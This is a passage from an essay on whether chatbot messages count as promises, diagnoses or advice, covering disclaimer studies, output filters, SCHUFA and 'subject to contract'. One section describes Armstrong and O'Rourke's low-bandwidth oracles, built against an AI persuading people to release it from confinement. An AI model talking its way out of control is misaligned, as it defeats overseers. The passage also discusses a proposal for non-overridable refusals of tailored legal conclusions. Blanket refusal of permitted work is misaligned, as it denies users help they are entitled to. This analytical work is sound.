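Newer results are more mixed. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 mental health cases and found disclaimers in 11% of them, with no clear trend from older to newer models. Twenty-one models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 models and most of Anthropic's, gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. The task also matters. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4o had stopped giving disclaimers on mammograms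 by November 2024, but *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found them in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays.

These studies count statements about what the model is, not advice to see a doctor. Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded such advice, which is still very common. Flathers and colleagues found it in 85% of answers. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patient questions to four models, and 97% of the answers told the patient to consult a professional. Grok 3 never gave a disclaimer in the 2025 study, but in the 2026 study 89% of its answers told the patient plainly or urgently to get medical help.

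Adding "See a doctor today" changes the advice itself, and a reader who follows it will reach someone with the standing to diagnose him. The disclaimer "I am not a doctor" leaves the rest of the message unchanged, and its effect depends on what kind of act the message is.

A disclaimer can keep a statement from being a promise. If a chatbot writes "I can't guarantee this, but refunds usually take five days," it has made no promise, because promising means taking on an obligation and the chatbot has not taken one on. A disclaimer does not cancel advice in the same way, so a chatbot that writes "I'm not a doctor, but you can stop taking those tablets" is still giving advice.

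A disclaimer is a good defense against a charge of holding out as a licensed professional, provided the chatbot doesn't also give a made-up license number. It is seldom a defense against a charge of unauthorized practice unless the statute makes it one, as Texas's did for legal software.

Otherwise a disclaimer mostly affects who gets the blame. A company can argue that a patient who had read the warning should not have relied on the answer. That would be fairer if warnings reliably made people more careful. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about health problems. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The conversations also differed in accuracy and tone, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the survey can't isolate the disclaimers' effect. But more than a third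 of people agreed with advice about headaches and disturbed vision that the researchers had classed as inaccurate, which shows why people might need help.

A warning may also be missing when a user needs it. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, Scott Winters's suit alleges that ChatGPT at first told him to see a physician but stopped doing so in later conversations.

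### Filters that look for acts

The airline could instead check each message for promises before sending it. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. To build one, people label a few thousand old messages as containing a promise, a diagnosis, advice or none of these. A model learns from the labels to score new messages, and the airline holds any message that scores above a threshold. The airline can also ask a language model whether a draft commits it to anything. Either method should work better if it also has the passenger's question and booking. The airline can then pass a held message to a human reviewer, have the chatbot rewrite it, or replace it with a standard reply.

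Indirect speech acts, whose force differs from their form ("Can you pass the salt?"), are an obvious difficulty. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, tested models from 2024 on sentences that perform different acts in different contexts. For example, a mother says, "Tomorrow's dinner menu is beef steak." This is information if her daughter has asked what is for dinner, but a promise if her daughter has just said she wants beef. People identified 77% of the indirect promises, Claude 3 Opus 73% and Mistral Large 54%.

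Newer models do well on clearer hints. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out what a speaker wanted from a picture and a remark. On the English items, Gemini 3 was right 93% of the time and GPT-5.2 82%. The average over all eight models, most of them small, fell to 45% for the vaguest hints, such as "The air feels stuffy" to get someone to open a window. The test has only 102 items, all of them requests, and some are easy to guess. Gemini 3 still got 80% of the English items right when the researchers swapped in unrelated pictures.

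In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept a question the same and changed the situation. On their 400 hardest items, models chose the right interpretation 45–67% of the time, against 88% for people. The gap is partly due to selection, because they kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed and then favored those that models tended to get wrong. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People understood this as an offer to help, but a model took it to mean "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." If an airline's filter misread an offer this way, it would let a commitment through.

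A company's chatbot is probably easier to interpret than a tactful sibling, because its promises tend to be explicit and the company can instruct it to write plainly. But the filter's job is harder than these tests in one way, because it has to find a few consequential messages among many ordinary ones, while in the tests the model only has to interpret a single sentence.

Suppose a company's chatbot sends 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 contain a promise, a diagnosis or advice that needs checking. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000.

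| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains such an act | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Contains none | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

The filter misses 500 acts and raises 19,800 false alarms, so only about a third of its flags are right (9,500 of 29,300). If *p* is the share of messages that contain an act, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

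*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *p*. At a refund desk where one message in five makes a commitment, the same filter would be right about 92% of the time. So a company would do better to run a filter where consequential acts are common than on everything its chatbot writes.

Human review of the 29,300 flagged messages would take about 244 hours at 30 seconds each. The reviewers would see two false alarms for every real act, and they would probably start clicking through without reading. A second automatic check could remove much of this work. If it kept 95% of the real acts and cleared 90% of the false alarms, about 82% of the remaining flags would be real acts, but the number of missed acts would rise from 500 to 975. These figures assume that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which two similar language models might well do. For refunds,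 the airline can do better by comparing flagged promises with its payment records.

Whether 500 misses are acceptable depends on what the filter missed. An airline can afford to honor 500 mistaken refunds, but a clinic can't accept its chatbot telling 500 patients to stop their medicine. False alarms also do harm if the filter holds back "Go to the emergency room now" while someone decides whether it counts as medical advice.

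A filter works by blocking messages before they reach the recipient. If the passenger never receives the promise, there is no uptake and the airline owes her nothing. The same goes for unlicensed advice that never reaches a patient. But detecting a promise doesn't establish whether anyone authorized it, and the airline will want to make most of the promises its refund desk sends. Passing the filter doesn't authorize a message either, so an unlicensed diagnosis that gets through is still unlicensed.

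### A short list of answers

Limiting the system to a few possible answers, all checked in advance, would be simpler. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for a more dramatic danger, an AI capable enough to talk people into releasing it from confinement. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions, and their "low-bandwidth" oracle must pick its answer from a list that people believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no."

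An answer chosen from a list of *m* options carries at most log₂ *m* bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, too little for a persuasive speech. But several short answers carry more information together, so answers that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. For example, two oracles that each give five bits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore settle whether each answer was right before asking the next question.

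Restricting a system to a fixed list of answers limits what it can persuade people to do, but not what its answers count as. Suppose a system examines biopsy slides and can return only "benign," "malignant" or "unclear," which is less than 1.6 bits of information. If the hospital enters the result in the patient's record as a finding, and surgeons plan operations from the record, then "malignant" is a complete diagnosis. The slide, the question and the hospital's rules supply what the word leaves out. Institutions often prefer to act through short, fixed expressions, like an umpire's "out" or a jury's "guilty," so reducing an answer to one word can make it more like an official act.

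Armstrong and O'Rourke come close to this problem when they discuss which questions are safe to ask. An oracle that names the stock most likely to rise may make it rise, because investors hear the answer and buy. In such a case, they write, the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it." They prefer questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. If *L* is the list, *R*(*o′*) the reward for answer *o′*, and *o* = ∅ means that the oracle stays silent, the condition is

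argmax*ₒ′*∈*L* E(*R*(*o′*) | *o* = ∅) = argmax*ₒ′*∈*L* E(*R*(*o′*)).

Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition rules out the question "Will this patient have surgery within a month?" because the answer may lead to the surgery. It allows "Is this tumor malignant?" because no answer changes the cells, even though the answer can change the patient's position with his hospital and his insurer. The condition therefore screens out self-fulfilling predictions but does not screen out diagnoses, since Armstrong and O'Rourke had no reason to worry about them.

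A fixed list of answers has an advantage over prose because the hospital can decide beforehand what each answer will do, as it can with a tool call. It could let "malignant" only move the slide to the front of a pathologist's queue, so that no diagnosis exists until the pathologist signs one. Similarly, an airline whose chatbot can send only 50 approved sentences knows that none of them offers $400, although it should leave "yes" off the list in case a customer asks for that amount. But a fixed list doesn't give anyone permission to act. If a company without a license sells one-word diagnoses directly to patients, the brevity of its answers is no defense under a statute like California's.

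### When a score counts as a decision

A rule that the pathologist makes the diagnosis may not hold in practice. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a private German company that gives lenders scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

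EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The court held that calculating the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that its score was only preparation for somebody else's decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

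The court also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't know it. Under the ruling, a company may produce such a score automatically only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that authorizes it with suitable safeguards.

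Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of a finding of fact about the banks. The same number from the same formula would presumably not count as one if loan officers often overruled it. The ruling interprets a data protection statute, so it is no authority on speech acts in general, and the court did not say that SCHUFA refused the loan. But the court did consider how people use an output rather than relying on its label. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, that city's data protection commissioner compared AI systems with credit agencies on the day of the ruling, because people often use AI systems to prepare decisions.

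By this reasoning, the hospital's system would be making decisions about patients if pathologists signed whatever it returned. A high rate of agreement would not prove that they were doing so, but the hospital could test for it by including slides with known errors without telling the pathologists, as a law firm can by planting errors in a model's drafts.

### Words that both sides agree do not bind

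English lawyers normally mark messages "subject to contract" when they want to negotiate a deal without making one. In *Joanne Properties Ltd v Moneything Capital Ltd & Anor* (2020), a borrower and its lenders disagreed over how to split £140,000 from the sale of a building. In an email headed "without prejudice and subject to contract," the lenders' solicitor proposed that his clients take £75,000. The borrower's solicitor sent a reply under the same heading that began "Agreed." A High Court judge held that they had made a contract, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision.

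"Subject to contract" means that neither side intends to be bound until they make a formal contract, and either may withdraw before then. Once negotiations begin on that basis, the condition covers later messages too, unless both sides drop it. They can drop it expressly, or a court can infer that they did if nothing else reasonably explains their conduct. In a 2010 case about machinery, the UK Supreme Court found that the parties had waived a similar condition, partly because they had done some of the work.

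The heading works where many disclaimers fail because both sides know the convention. Austin held that a performative needs an accepted procedure to work, and this heading is lawyers' accepted procedure for preventing one from taking effect. It settles both whether a contract exists and whether anyone is bound.

The court noted that both lawyers were experienced and "must be taken to know what the label means." An airline can't assume its passengers know this. If the phrase appears above every message, including those about opening hours, a passenger has no reason to think it has particular relevance to her refund. Consumer law may also limit the phrase's effect. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a business tells a consumer about a service becomes part of their contract if she takes it into account when deciding to buy. The act allows for a qualification that the business gave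 on the same occasion, but a court may refuse to enforce unfair terms and notices.

A plain sentence in the right place would be more likely to work, for example "Your refund is not approved until you receive an email with a refund number." The passenger can see which step is missing and how she will know when it has happened. This wording should usually prevent a reasonable customer from treating the chat as a promise. It would help less if the chatbot misdescribed the airline's policy, as in *Moffatt*, where the claim did not depend on a contract. Even then, a clear warning could make it less reasonable to rely on the description.

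Marking unlicensed advice "subject to contract" doesn't make it lawful. The label makes no sense on advice to stop taking medication, because the advice was never binding and the danger is that the patient will follow it. A patient also can't waive a licensing rule the way two businesses can agree to give up claims against each other.

### The "uncrossable threshold"

*Designed to Cross*, a Stanford Law School essay about Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI, argues that developers should build systems that cannot give legal advice. It places an "uncrossable threshold" between legal information and "a tailored legal conclusion about a specific user's specific legal situation." On this view, ChatGPT crossed that threshold when it told Graciela Dela Torre that her lawyer was wrong. The essay also criticizes disclaimers and terms of service, which it says "shift blame" without changing the system.

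The essay proposes that the system be hard-coded to refuse to give tailored legal conclusions, with no way for users to override the refusal. The system would also keep confidential logs of how it reached any answer to a legal question, and would tell users what relevant information it lacked, such as which court's rules applied. An outside body would vet systems before release, and developers whose systems passed would face less liability. A court would then consider whether the developer had built reasonable controls, as it does with the design of a dangerous machine, without having to judge every conversation separately.

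According to the essay, a reasonable design of this kind already existed in 2012, but the essay doesn't describe a working system or a test of one. The logs and the notices look feasible. The refusals are much harder, because the system must recognize a tailored conclusion before it can refuse to give one. That requires a classifier, which will miss some tailored conclusions and flag other text by mistake. Hard-coding a rule ensures that a program treats the same input the same way each time, but not that it treats the input correctly.

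Users can also get around the line without tricking anyone. A tenant might ask, "What are the rights of a tenant who reported a broken boiler in writing six weeks ago and has heard nothing?" The chatbot can answer with a general statement of the law, and she will know what to do about her own boiler. To prevent this, the system would have to withhold general information whenever it fit the user's situation.

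The essay's example suggests that tailoring isn't the only test. A man buying a used car asks Apple's assistant Siri whether the warranty is reasonable. Siri compares it with those of 13 other dealers and tells him he won't find a better deal nearby. This is a recommendation to one person about one transaction, but the essay seems to allow it, because no lawyer would do this work for a car buyer and the answer is very useful to him. That judgment about harms and benefits is sensible, but it is hard to write into a fixed refusal.

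A developer could build an uncrossable threshold by giving up most of what a language model can do. Users would choose from a menu of topics, and the program would show only passages that lawyers had written in advance, much like an on-screen version of Norman Dacey's book. If the program instead chose a passage based on the tenant's description of her problem, it would be close to telling her which form she needed, which the Florida Supreme Court did not let Marilyn Brumbaugh do.

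Developers who want to keep a conversational format can still reduce how often their systems give tailored conclusions. The outside body could measure how often this happens by sending test questions, including some phrased in general terms, as the tenant's was. It would then have to decide how many failures to allow in a certified system, since any system that answers legal questions in its own words will have some.
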